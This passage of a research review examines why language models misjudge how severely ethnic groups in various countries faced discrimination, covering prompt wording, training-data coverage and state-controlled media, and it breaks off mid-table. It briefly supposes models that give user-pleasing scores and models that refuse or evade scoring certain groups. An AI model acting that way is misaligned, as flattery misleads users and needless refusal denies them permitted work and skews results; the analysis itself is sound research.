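Post-training that makes a model careful about subjects such as racism might lead it to give scores that acknowledge a group's suffering rather than scores that could seem dismissive. This is also a conjecture, but a benchmark from November 2026 provides some related evidence.

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 pairs of invented people with identical qualifications. One person in each pair came from a privileged group, typically a White man, and the other from a marginalised one. The models had to predict what was likely to happen to the two and, separately, decide what should happen. In 255 of the pairs, nearly all about hiring or housing, the decision prompt ended with an instruction that the model must select one candidate.

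The order of the candidates had a strong effect on these forced choices. Bhargava and colleagues scored direction from +1, if every choice that favoured anyone favoured the privileged candidate, to −1, if every such choice favoured the marginalised one. For hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a score of +0.68 when the privileged candidate came first and −0.91 when the marginalised candidate did. It mostly picked whoever was listed first. The average of the two scores cancels out the order:

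$$\frac{0.68 + (-0.91)}{2} \approx -0.11$$

Half the difference between them, 0.80, is the preference for the first position. With order averaged out this way, all six models favoured the marginalised candidate, by 0.11 to 0.58 in hiring and 0.03 to 0.83 in housing.

One would expect this from models with a sympathetic leaning, but it is weak evidence about severity scores because the leaning appeared when the models had to choose between equal candidates. Once Bhargava and colleagues removed the instruction to select one candidate, GPT-5.5 treated the two equally in all of these pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 94 per cent of them. The severity prompt also forces an answer, but the models can always choose 1.

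Scoring the discrimination a group faced in the past is also closer to predicting what happens than to deciding what should happen. When the models predicted different outcomes for the two candidates, they usually expected the privileged one to do better, which is consistent with documented discrimination. The benchmark records which candidate came out ahead but not by how much, so it can't show whether the models expected too much discrimination. Its scenarios are in English and centred on the United States.

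It also does not show that post-training caused the leaning, because it does not compare a model before and after that stage. Researchers could make this comparison by having the pretrained and post-trained versions of an open model score the same identity labels. Mor-Lan and colleagues did something similar when they measured how instruction tuning affected the preference for American answers.

Post-training doesn't make every model more generous to minorities. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) asked four post-trained models to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly a person had felt an emotion, such as sadness after a series of job rejections. They varied the person's race, nationality or religion and assigned the model an identity too. Llama 3.1 8B rated the emotions of minority groups as less intense overall, and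 those of people who shared its assigned identity as more intense.

The severity prompt also assigns the model the identity of a cultural sociologist. Chatterjee and colleagues used this role in every version, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

### Asking about "my situation"

The phrase "my situation" in the severity prompt could also raise scores, because a model that has learned to please users might avoid telling a user that their group has suffered little. All three versions of the prompt share this wording, so it can't explain the differences in scores between them.

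Keough's study comes closest to a test. The models received each person's details either in the third person, as a clinician would enter them, or as a first-person self-description. First-person wording lowered the depression scores by 0.32 points (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 0.41). That is a very small effect on a 24-point range, equivalent to about 0.05 of a level on the severity scale. The wording had no detectable effect on GPT-4o mini, the one model that both studies used.

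The comparison is imperfect because Keough collected the two sets of answers twelve days apart and, in the third-person prompt, also requested a longer set of answers to another questionnaire. Rating one's own symptoms also differs from asking a sociologist to rate the position of one's people. Still, the only available measurement is evidence against the idea that first-person wording inflates scores. Replacing "my situation" with "this group's position" in the severity prompt would test that idea directly.

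### Leading questions in the chain-of-thought prompt

Large overestimates were almost three times as common under chain-of-thought prompting as under the scoring rules. But the steps were one-sided, so this difference does not show that reasoning in steps itself makes a model exaggerate.

Two of the prompt's three questions were about oppression and long-term disadvantage. The third, about the group's position in public institutions, was neutral. None was about periods of inclusion or evidence for a low score.

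What a model has already written influences what it writes next, so the text before a score could affect the score. The model may have written several sentences about exclusion and none about access before giving the number.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. Bhargava and colleagues measured how much more often a model treated the candidates equally when deciding than when predicting. In a simplified version of their prompts, they deleted the word "likely" from the question about what each candidate was "most likely to get". For the open model GPT-OSS 120B, the difference fell from 0.51 to 0.06, apparently because the model no longer treated the question as a request for a prediction. For Mistral Large 3, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.76. Deleting "should" from the other question changed the average by less than 0.03 for every model.

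That makes leading questions a credible explanation for the rise in overestimates, but Chatterjee and colleagues did not test it. Their study has no prompt that asks for reasoning without steering it. Two extra prompts would be enough:

- One would ask the model to reason in steps, with balanced questions, such as what access the group has had to schools and public office and what evidence supports a lower score. If overestimates remained common, reasoning itself would be the likely cause.
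- The other would tell the model to consider the original three questions but to return only a number. If overestimates remained common here, the questions would be to blame.

### Shifts that differ between groups

Subtracting a level shift works only if the shift is about the same for every group. Keough's results show how it can fail.

In the American survey, White adults averaged 2.91 on the depression questionnaire and Black adults 3.24. The simulated averages were about 7.15 for White adults and 7.01 for Black adults, which is 4.24 and 3.77 points too high. Subtracting 4 from both gives 3.15 and 3.01, which are roughly at the right level, but White adults still score higher than Black adults, the reverse of the survey result. The gap between Hispanic and White adults also disappeared in the simulation.

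By contrast, the simulation exaggerated the difference between people on low and high incomes. The real difference was 2.02 points, and the simulated one was 4.75. This was partly because the description of the low-income people also mentioned Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and real Medicaid recipients score higher than others with similar earnings. When the comparison group matched on both income and Medicaid coverage, the overestimate of low-income people's scores fell from 5.48 to 4.21 points.

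These results don't suggest a simple sympathy for disadvantaged groups, which would have inflated Black people's scores more than White people's. The models' results also differed. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 kept Black patients about 0.2 points above White patients, while Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 put them 0.4 and 0.6 points below.

A shift that varies by group would damage severity scores more than a uniform one. Adding two levels to the majority's score and none to the minorities' can reverse the groups' order, which is one way a country such as Algeria could end up with a low correlation.

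Shifts in a model's scores may also depend on the country. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham put 20.3 million queries to ChatGPT about countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. The model was GPT-4o mini, and it had to choose between two places each time, according to the blog post *When Models Map the World* (2026). The University of Kentucky, where one of the researchers works, reports that almost all low-income countries, especially those in Africa, ranked at the bottom for "Where are people smarter?" Rankings of neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro closely followed existing social and racial divides.

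This kind of audit can't measure a level shift, because a forced choice between two places always produces a ranking, however slight the model's preference, and there is no correct answer to compare it with. The audit does show that one of the models in the severity study has strong general associations with places. If a poor country's bad reputation also affected the severity scores, it might raise them for every group there, including the most privileged, but no one has checked whether it does. Kerche and colleagues trace the rankings partly to a long history of unequal information about different parts of the world.

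## Thinly documented histories and what a model can recall

Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on some countries because their training data contained less about those countries' histories of exclusion. This explanation assumes that a model trained on few documents about a country's ethnic groups recalls little of their history. The model would then have to fill the gap with general patterns, such as how states usually treat minorities, or with what happened in better-known countries, and reach the wrong score as a result.

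Chatterjee and colleagues did not measure training data, so their study contains no direct evidence that thin coverage caused the errors. Measuring it would have been nearly impossible for these three models because Google and OpenAI have not published the text they used. The available evidence comes from other models and mostly from other tasks.

### Counting text by country

Researchers who audited the web corpus C4 in 2021 found that 51.3 per cent of its pages came from servers in the United States. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that English still makes up nearly half of a typical month's additions to Common Crawl, the web archive behind most training collections.

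*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections with 30.9 billion documents between them. It used web addresses to assign documents to countries, such as ".dz" for Algeria, but this worked for only 26 per cent of them. The amount of text differed between world regions by a factor of more than 100. British English was the largest combination of language and country, with 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa in Malawi had 546.

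These country assignments are rough. Even for the web addresses that Al Ghussin and colleagues considered most reliable, the assigned country matched the country in the page's language settings only 41 per cent of the time and the server's location only 22 per cent of the time.

A bigger problem for the coverage explanation is that such audits classify text by where it comes from, whereas a severity score depends on what the text is about. A history of the Kabyles on a French university's website counts as French. The amount of text from a region can differ greatly from the amount about it. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 audit in which South America supplied less than 0.2 per cent of training data on average. Yet Brazil had the highest correlation of the ten countries in the severity study. Scholars in the United States and Europe have written a great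 deal about slavery and race in Brazil, and an audit by origin would count none of it as South American.

Counts by language can mislead in a similar way. The 53 African-language editions of Wikipedia together hold less than 5 per cent of its articles, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), but much of the writing about Africa is in English, French or Arabic. When Al Ghussin and colleagues used only a sample of the English pages, the whole Caribbean seemed to lack text on the cultural topics they were tracking. The gap disappeared once they included all the English pages, which increased the English text for the affected regions about fiftyfold.

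Coverage also depends on how many independent sources the text comes from. In 34 per cent of the language-country pairs that Al Ghussin and colleagues analysed, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In 83 pairs, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm that publishes machine translations. A dominant site could also belong to a government, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) draws all its state-media articles from the FineWeb corpora.

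Text can be sorted by subject, but the results can mislead. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) sorts image captions by country. The United States led in four of the collections, with between 13.6 and 21.2 per cent of the captions that could be matched to a country. In another, Iceland came first with 10.2 per cent, which probably reflects how the collection was put together more than worldwide interest in Iceland.

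Training text almost certainly covers countries very unevenly. But none of these audits counts documents about Berbers in Algeria or the Merina in Madagascar, and the example of Brazil shows that a document's country of origin can be a poor substitute for such a count.

### How often a fact has to appear

OLMo is the easiest family of models in which to study how recall of a fact relates to its frequency in the training data, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes that data and many intermediate versions of the models, known as checkpoints. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether OLMo 7B could recall 1,197 simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact, they also counted the training documents that contained both names.

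Once the model had read about 1.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), its chance of answering correctly rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents, with a correlation of 0.93. Going from 10 documents to 100 would therefore help about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If the same holds for the histories of ethnic groups, a few hundred extra documents could matter a lot for a Malagasy group and hardly at all for African Americans.

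The figure of 0.93 describes averages over many facts, and frequency predicts the recall of any single fact much less well. Liu and colleagues also predicted whether the model could recall each fact by checking whether the fact's count exceeded a fixed threshold chosen for each language. The accuracy of these predictions ranged from 60 per cent in Spanish to 84 per cent in Greek. It was 82 per cent in English, but the model could recall roughly 80 per cent of the English facts, so predicting that it could recall all of them would have been nearly as accurate.

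The model also answered some questions correctly in languages where the fact was rare, mostly because the same fact was common in English. This transfer was limited mainly to names and worked best for languages that use the Latin alphabet. The experiment did not test whether a model can use in English what it has learned from French or Arabic text, which matters more for the severity study because its prompt was in English.

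#### Changing the data and retraining

Common facts may be easier to learn for reasons other than their frequency. To address this, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, took an early checkpoint of OLMo 2, replaced selected documents in the next stretch of training text, and trained the model on that stretch again.

In one version, the researchers removed the documents that mentioned both names in a fact, replacing 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of the text. The model then learned fewer of the facts it had originally picked up at that point, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. When they removed every document that mentioned either name, 17 to 44 per cent of the text, the model no longer learned those facts. When they brought relevant documents forward from a later stretch, the model learned many,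 but not all, of the facts earlier. In each case, its accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

These results are strong evidence that training documents about a subject cause a model to recall it. They also suggest that a model learns about a group partly from pages that don't directly describe its treatment, which makes coverage harder to count.

Another experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues is closer to severity scoring because it concerns a biased association rather than a fact. The model was better at identifying whom a pronoun referred to when the person's gender matched the stereotype for their profession. The researchers swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions, and the bias shrank. The amount of text about each profession did not change, so the content of the documents made the difference.

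How much text a model needs is less clear. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added paraphrases of four fictional texts to the training data of a small OLMo model until it had learned their content. This took about 6.5 million tokens per text, or 0.003 per cent of the training data, which is equivalent to about 6,500 versions of a 1,000-token article. Current commercial models are far larger and probably need many fewer repetitions, but they may still learn little from a single good encyclopedia entry about a small people.

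#### Weaker results on other tasks

Frequency predicts much less in two other studies. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) measures how much better OLMo 7B became at preferring right answers to wrong ones between 83 billion and 2.46 trillion tokens of training. The answer's frequency was the best predictor of this improvement but explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. This result is compatible with the strong correlation Liu and colleagues found, because models learn most of the common facts early and this study measured later gains.

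*MemoReason* (2026) gave a newer OLMo model 100 documents with questions about them, then replaced the real names with invented ones. If familiarity with a name helps, replacing frequent names should hurt performance more. The correlation was −0.10 (95 per cent interval −0.25 to 0.03), so there was no clear effect. But the model could read the documents, so it didn't need to recall much.

Scoring severity falls between these tasks. The model has to recall a history unaided, as in the experiments where frequency mattered most, and then weigh several facts to place it on a scale. Frequency should affect the recall more than the weighing.

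### What models know about different countries

HiST-LLM, a benchmark from 2024, found large differences in models' accuracy on the history of different regions and periods. The models it tested are now several generations old. Two studies from 2026 provide more current evidence, one about a country with abundant written history and the other about facts that seldom appear in ordinary prose.

#### The Polish history examination

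In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models three years of history papers from Poland's school-leaving examination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.6 and 96.2 per cent, while the average human candidate scored 44.1. Both did almost as well on Polish history as on world history. The other six models scored 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6 per cent on world history and 91.7 on Polish history.

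The best models can therefore nearly eliminate the gap in their knowledge of a particular country, at least one as well documented as Poland. Some of their success may come from memorization, since the exam papers and official answers are online. The severity study used older models, including a smaller relative of GPT-4o, which was itself among the weaker performers on these exams.

Trzoss and colleagues conclude that on the hardest questions the models lacked historical reasoning more than they lacked facts. When asked about communist Poland, for example, some models named the right people and ideas but put them in the wrong period or order. A model makes a somewhat similar mistake when it scores Algeria's majority as though French rule had never ended, and more documents about French rule would not correct it.

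#### Nigerian statistics

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models fail on African facts because they don't know them or because they struggle with African languages. Native speakers wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin about population and health statistics, and translated them into English. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table gives the average accuracy in English and in Yorùbá, the language in which the models did worst.

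| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Accuracy on the Nigerian questions trailed accuracy on the American and British ones by about 30 points in English and 16 in Yorùbá, with the other languages in between. The gap was smaller in Yorùbá because accuracy roughly halved for all three countries, and Nigeria's remained about two fifths of the others'. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed the average by less than two points. Most of the failures therefore came from missing knowledge. No model got more than 31 per cent of the Nigerian questions right in any language, including the three that scored between 66 and 79 per cent on the American and British ones.

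Part of the gap may come from how the team collected the answers. For Britain and America, an AI research assistant found the figures online and the question writers then checked them. This method may have favoured facts that are easy to find. For Nigeria, a single survey report supplied 81 of the 100 answers.

The amount of text online about a country explains the results less well than the headline gap suggests. There is far more about the United States than about the United Kingdom, but the models did equally well on both. Perhaps extra text stops helping beyond a certain point, although accuracy of 50 per cent leaves plenty of room for improvement. Accuracy also varied widely with the type of fact. When Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries, it correctly answered 96 per cent of the questions on culture and 98 per cent of those on politics, but only 26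 per cent of those on statistics. They suspect that the statistics are hard to learn because they are in tables in PDF reports, while training data is mostly running prose.

A severity score draws on both political history and social statistics. The model recalled the political history, including colonisation, independence and civil war, almost perfectly for the whole continent. Whether a minority has equal access to secondary schools or civil service jobs is more likely to be recorded in a statistical table. A current model may therefore recall why Madagascar was a French colony but not which Malagasy groups went to university.

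#### Recalling several facts at once

A model also has to recall more than one fact to give a sound severity score, which makes gaps more likely. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items taken from Wikipedia tables. Without extra reasoning time, no model reached 37 per cent on a measure that penalises both missing and invented items. Scores rose sharply when the researchers supplied the relevant Wikipedia page.

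Companies routinely train models on Wikipedia, so the models had probably seen much of this information but could not retrieve it. Rating a group's exclusion from "several major areas of life", as the scoring rules require, similarly requires the model to recall a list of laws, institutions and periods. The score could fall if the model misses an item and rise if it invents one.

### Falling back on general patterns

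A model that knows little about a country might treat it as a typical one. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) found something like this when four models predicted the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. After adjustment for income, health and other personal circumstances, people's actual answers differed from those in the United States by between −2.1 and +1.0 points, depending on the country. In the models' predictions, nearly all of these differences fell between −0.5 and +0.5. The models also gave income about the same importance everywhere, although it matters more for life satisfaction in poorer countries.

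An experiment in the same study suggests a possible mechanism. The researchers showed the models made-up research on two absurd conditions, such as hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion, in which one condition made people happier and the other made them less happy. They then asked about five new conditions whose wording changed gradually from one to the other. GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama shifted their predictions with the wording, while Claude's hardly changed. A model that generalises from wording might give a little-known people the score of a better-documented one with a similar name or description.

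A model might also borrow from a particular country. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had nine open models predict answers to the World Values Survey in 59 countries. In Iraq, more than 95 per cent of respondents trust their family completely, compared with about 60 per cent in the United States. One of the most accurate models, GLM-4-9B, predicted around 40 per cent for both. On more than half of the questions, its predictions for Iraqis were closer to Americans' actual answers than to Iraqis'.

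A model can also err when it has relevant knowledge that the prompt doesn't bring out. When Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B in English whether Jordanians would choose freedom or security, it gave freedom a probability of 100 per cent, but 90 per cent of Jordanian respondents chose security. When the question was in Arabic, the model put security at 79 per cent, so it evidently had some information about Jordan that the English prompt had not brought out. The severity study used only English prompts, so it could have missed knowledge in the same way.

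A model that relied on general patterns because it had little information about a country's groups would give them similar severity scores, too high for the privileged and too low for the mistreated. Most of the errors for Madagascar are only one level and could be of this kind, but whether those scores were too high or too low is unpublished. Algeria's worst errors look different, because the models spread the groups involved across the scale, from 1 to 4, and often put them at the wrong end.

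### Accuracy, income and internet access

When researchers don't have counts of training documents, they often compare a model's accuracy with national statistics that should correlate with online coverage, such as the share of people who use the internet. Countries where more people use the internet presumably produce more web text.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, used four models to predict what people in 125 countries believe about their compatriots' willingness to pay for climate action. The errors were smaller in richer countries and in those with more internet access. Depending on the model, internet access accounted for 8 to 24 per cent of the variation in error between countries, and income per person for 11 to 27 per cent, so either measure alone left at least 73 per cent unexplained.

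In the value survey, Jian and colleagues found that most of their models were more accurate for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and more innovation, and almost all were more accurate for better-governed countries. Accuracy varied only modestly across the 59 countries, with a standard deviation between 2.9 and 5.5 per cent of each model's average. It varied most for the largest Qwen model of the nine tested, so a larger model was not necessarily more consistent across countries.

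Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet use. After they adjusted for personal characteristics, though, Claude's remaining country errors were largely unrelated to these indicators, unlike those of the other three models. If thin coverage fully explained the errors, one would expect Claude's to follow these indicators more closely, since its developer presumably faces much the same shortage of text about poor countries.

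#### Why these correlations are hard to interpret

Rich countries tend to have better internet access, better-run governments and more reliable surveys. A model can look less accurate in a poor country because its training data contains little about that country, because the survey there was noisier, or because people there differ more from the world average. Correlating accuracy with one indicator at a time can't separate these explanations.

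Powdthavee and Geiger gave the models national statistics along with each country's name. As a check, they then attached the wrong names to the statistics, and the average error changed by less than one percentage point. With the statistics available, the models apparently used little of what they had learned about the named country, so a shortage of text about it is a doubtful explanation for their mistakes on this task.

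Adding text to a model's training is a better test. Jian and colleagues compared Llama 2 with versions further trained on text in one of six other languages. Average accuracy improved for speakers of all six, but the gain for Arabic-speaking countries was only about 1.6 per cent. Accuracy rose by 3.4 per cent for Morocco and 0.9 per cent for Egypt, and fell by 1.2 per cent for Jordan. Adding text in a country's language is evidently not the same as adding text about that country.

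The severity study is too small to reliably detect correlations of this size. With ten countries, a correlation must be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant. Powdthavee and Geiger report shares of variation from 8 to 27 per cent, which correspond to correlations between 0.28 and 0.52. If the true relationship in severity scores were equally strong, a study of ten countries would have between a one-in-nine and a one-in-three chance of detecting it. An 80 per cent chance would require about 27 countries for the strongest of these correlations and about 96 for the weakest.

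### Thin coverage and its rivals in the severity study

The correlations for the ten countries don't follow wealth or connectivity. Sweden and Finland are richer and better connected than Brazil but had lower correlations. Their small samples make this weak evidence, however. Some of the clearest mistakes, such as those with "Indian" in the United States and "White" in Palestine, also involved heavily documented places.

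The 12 answers about Madagascar, which seems the natural example of a thinly documented country, are too few to be evidence either way. The remaining case, Algeria, is hard to explain by thin coverage because the models justified their 4s with French colonial rule, a real part of its history, and its war of independence is among the best-documented anticolonial wars. If the models had lacked information about Algeria, they should have struggled to justify a 4.

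Coverage could still explain these misjudgements, because a model could cite "the legacy of colonisation" for nearly any African country without any specific information about it. Its training text might cover French rule in Algeria but include very little about which groups ran the ministries and universities after 1962. The model would then fall back on the general pattern that colonised peoples are oppressed. This version of the coverage explanation depends more on an imbalance in the text about Algeria than on a shortage of it.

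Even so, the model would need very little information to avoid the mistake. Arab Muslims are the majority in Algeria and govern the country, and any model trained on an encyclopedia article about Algeria has encountered both facts. The scale doesn't make clear whether it measures past treatment or present position, which explains the 4s at least as well as thin documentation does. The students' inconsistent scores could also lower the correlation, whatever the models had learned.

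Thin coverage more plausibly explains the opposite errors, such as GPT-4o mini's low scores for "North African" and "Nord-africaine". If the students had Berbers in mind, the model may not have learned, or may have failed to recall, how the Algerian state treated them after independence. But the label is vague, and even a model that could recall Berber history thoroughly might have interpreted it as referring to the majority.

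To help settle this, historians could check whether the models' written explanations for Algerian labels contain specific, correct facts about the group, such as laws, dates and institutions, or only statements that would fit any former colony. If the explanations are as detailed as those for Brazil, thin coverage is an unlikely cause. However, a model's explanation does not always reflect what determined its score.

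### A direct test of the coverage explanation

Researchers could test the whole chain with an open model such as OLMo. They would need to compare groups that differ in coverage but not in the other things that can lower agreement.

Researchers could first choose several hundred ethnic groups in at least 30 countries and describe each one unambiguously, for example as "Kabyles, a Berber people of northern Algeria". The prompt would state the period to score. Several raters who know the country would score each group independently, and the researchers would keep only groups on which the raters largely agreed. This would remove most of the doubt about labels and reference scores.

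The next step would be to count the training documents that mention both the group and the country, under all common spellings and in all relevant languages. Liu and colleagues made similar counts with a search tool called WIMBD. The researchers would need to check a sample by hand, because Nadkarni and colleagues found that only a fraction of the documents that mention both names in a fact could be used to answer a question about it. They should also record how many different websites the documents come from and how many of the documents are mainly about persecution.

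They could then estimate how the model's error depends on the number of documents:

$$|m_g - h_g| = \alpha_c + \lambda_h + \beta \log_{10}(1 + d_g) + \varepsilon_g$$

Here $m_g$ is the model's score for group $g$, $h_g$ is the reference score and $d_g$ is the number of documents. The term $\alpha_c$ is the same for every group in a country, so it absorbs national wealth, internet access, governance and anything else those groups share. The term $\lambda_h$ is the same for all groups with the same reference score, which keeps the ends of the scale and differences in spread from distorting the comparison. The coefficient $\beta$ is the change in error for each tenfold increase in documents, and $\varepsilon_g$ is the error that the other terms don't explain. If the coverage explanation is right, $\beta$ should be negative. A short factual quiz about each group would show whether the model recalls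 the history of groups with more documents better.

A negative $\beta$ would show only a correlation, so the final step would be to add documents and retrain the model. The researchers could randomly divide 60 thinly documented groups into three sets of 20. For the first set, they would add balanced histories that cover both exclusion and access. For the second, they would add the same amount of text about persecution alone, and for the third, the same amount of unrelated text. None of the added documents should contain a severity score. After retraining, they would repeat the quiz and the severity scoring for all 60 groups.

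| Recall in the quiz | Severity scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Move closer to the reference scores | Thin coverage caused much of the error |
| Improves | Stay as far from the reference scores as before | The model uses different thresholds or judges severity differently |
| Improves | Rise after persecution histories but not after balanced ones | The content of the text matters more than its amount |
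| Does not improve | Stay the same | The added text was too little to test the explanation |

The experiment looks feasible. If each text took up 0.003 per cent of the training data, as in *Train Once, Answer All*, one text for each of 40 groups would take up about 0.12 per cent. The researchers would have to repeat each training run several times, because Nadkarni and colleagues got slightly different results when they reran the same training on the same data.

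The main weakness is that OLMo 7B is much less capable than current commercial systems, and a small model may score severity badly even when it can recall the history. A positive result would show that thin coverage can cause wrong scores, but not how much it affects the scores of a model trained on far more text. With closed models, researchers can only supply the documents in the prompt and see whether the score improves, much as Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did with Wikipedia pages. An improvement would show that the model had either lacked the information or failed to recall it, but not which.

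## Politically controlled and disputed histories in training text

A model can also learn from a lot of text about a country and still get a misleading picture of its history if one side wrote most of that text. Governments often have reasons to hide or justify how they treated a minority. In other cases, governments, communities and scholars publish contradictory accounts, and the model learns from all of them. In both situations, a count of the documents about a group would suggest good coverage.

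### How politics could change a severity score

Censorship removes accounts of persecution before anyone can collect them as training data, which should lower the score of the group that suffered. State media can have the same effect by repeating the official version until it appears more often than the others. But official versions can also emphasize suffering. A government that says little about its own conduct may publish a lot about the crimes of a former colonial power, which could raise the majority's score while lowering those of minorities.

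Censorship and repetition can lead a model to the same severity score but leave it with different knowledge. Suppose the web contains 200 documents about a minority, and 100 of them describe severe persecution. If censors delete 80 of those 100, then 20 of the remaining 120 documents describe it, or 17 per cent. If state outlets instead publish 400 documents that omit the persecution, 100 of 600 describe it, also 17 per cent. A model that follows the most common account would probably give a low score in both cases. In the second case, though, its training text contains five times as many descriptions of the persecution, so it might describe the persecution if asked a more specific question.

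Rival accounts of the same history can raise or lower a model's severity score, depending on which account is more common in the training text that the prompt draws on. Which account is more common may change with the language of the prompt.

Post-training can add another distortion if it teaches a model to refuse or evade questions about certain groups. Suppose ten groups in a country should average 2.5, but the model refuses to score two that should each get a 5. The other eight average 1.9, so discrimination in that country looks milder than it was, even though every score the model gave is correct.

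| Process | What changes | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Accounts of persecution disappear | Too low for the persecuted group |
| State media | The official version becomes more common | Too low for groups the government mistreats, perhaps too high for those it presents as victims of foreigners |
| Rival accounts | The text contradicts itself | Depends on the dominant account and perhaps on the prompt's language |
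| Refusal or evasion | The model avoids the question | No score, or a vague one near the middle |

These directions are inferences. The available studies measure attitudes to governments, accounts of events and refusals, and none of them measures severity scores.

### State-written text in Chinese training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on state media. Five of its six studies cover China, partly because researchers can trace the scripts the Chinese government writes for newspaper articles.

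Researchers compared the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, with two sets of state-coordinated articles. One set contained 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

A document counted as a match if its five-word sequences scored at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, for similarity with those of a state article. For two texts of equal length with no internal repetition, a score of 0.2 means that they share a fifth of their sequences. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia.

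The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, where between 3.3 and 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather stayed close to the overall rate. The keywords didn't include ethnic minorities, so the share of state-written text in documents about Uyghurs or Tibetans could be higher or lower.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, where a filter that blocks official sites would miss them. The count also can't measure censorship, because deleted documents can't be matched.

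Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised state text. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models were trained on state text, but a model can memorise a phrase without its answers reflecting the view behind it.

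#### Training a model on state news

To test whether state text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on general Chinese web text, then gave all three the same instruction tuning in English. They used GPT-4o to assess whether the versions' answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a model without the extra Chinese text.

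After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time when the question was in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web pages answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

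The effect was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share some of its characters, such as Japanese, though it also reached English.

Because the researchers controlled the model's training text, the experiment is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation would be. The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, because the state articles came at the end of training and models tend to retain text they see late in training better. The questions were about leaders, institutions and the political system, so the experiment doesn't show that the same articles would lower a severity score for Uyghurs.

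### Different answers in different languages

If a model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with 70 prompts about China, each in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. For prompts about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

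In a larger test with language models as judges, the figure was 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The more capable models differed more between the two languages. Waight and colleagues have since replicated the comparison with newer models.

The sixth study, by Waight and colleagues, helps to answer the objection that people may simply write more warmly about their own country in their own language, whether or not the state controls the media. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their official language. The researchers put about 134 prompts per country to four models, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press was, the more the local-language answers favoured its government compared with the English ones. In the countries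 with the freest press, the local-language answers differed little from the English ones or were less favourable, although ordinary patriotism should have made them more favourable there too.

This comparison shows only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. The comparison includes Brazil, Finland and Sweden from the severity study but not Algeria, Palestine or Madagascar.

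The severity prompt was always in English, which probably limited the influence of state media. If it had been in the respondent's language, model scores might have differed more from human scores in countries with a controlled press.

### How much state media other languages contain

WorldStateMedia, the dataset behind *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, shows how the Chinese case compares with others. It contains 118 million articles in 114 languages from outlets that governments own, run or strongly influence. Some of these outlets are public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, so the dataset labels outlets as controlled or independent.

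| Language | State media, share of all web pages in the language | Controlled outlets, share of those state media pages |
|---|---|---|
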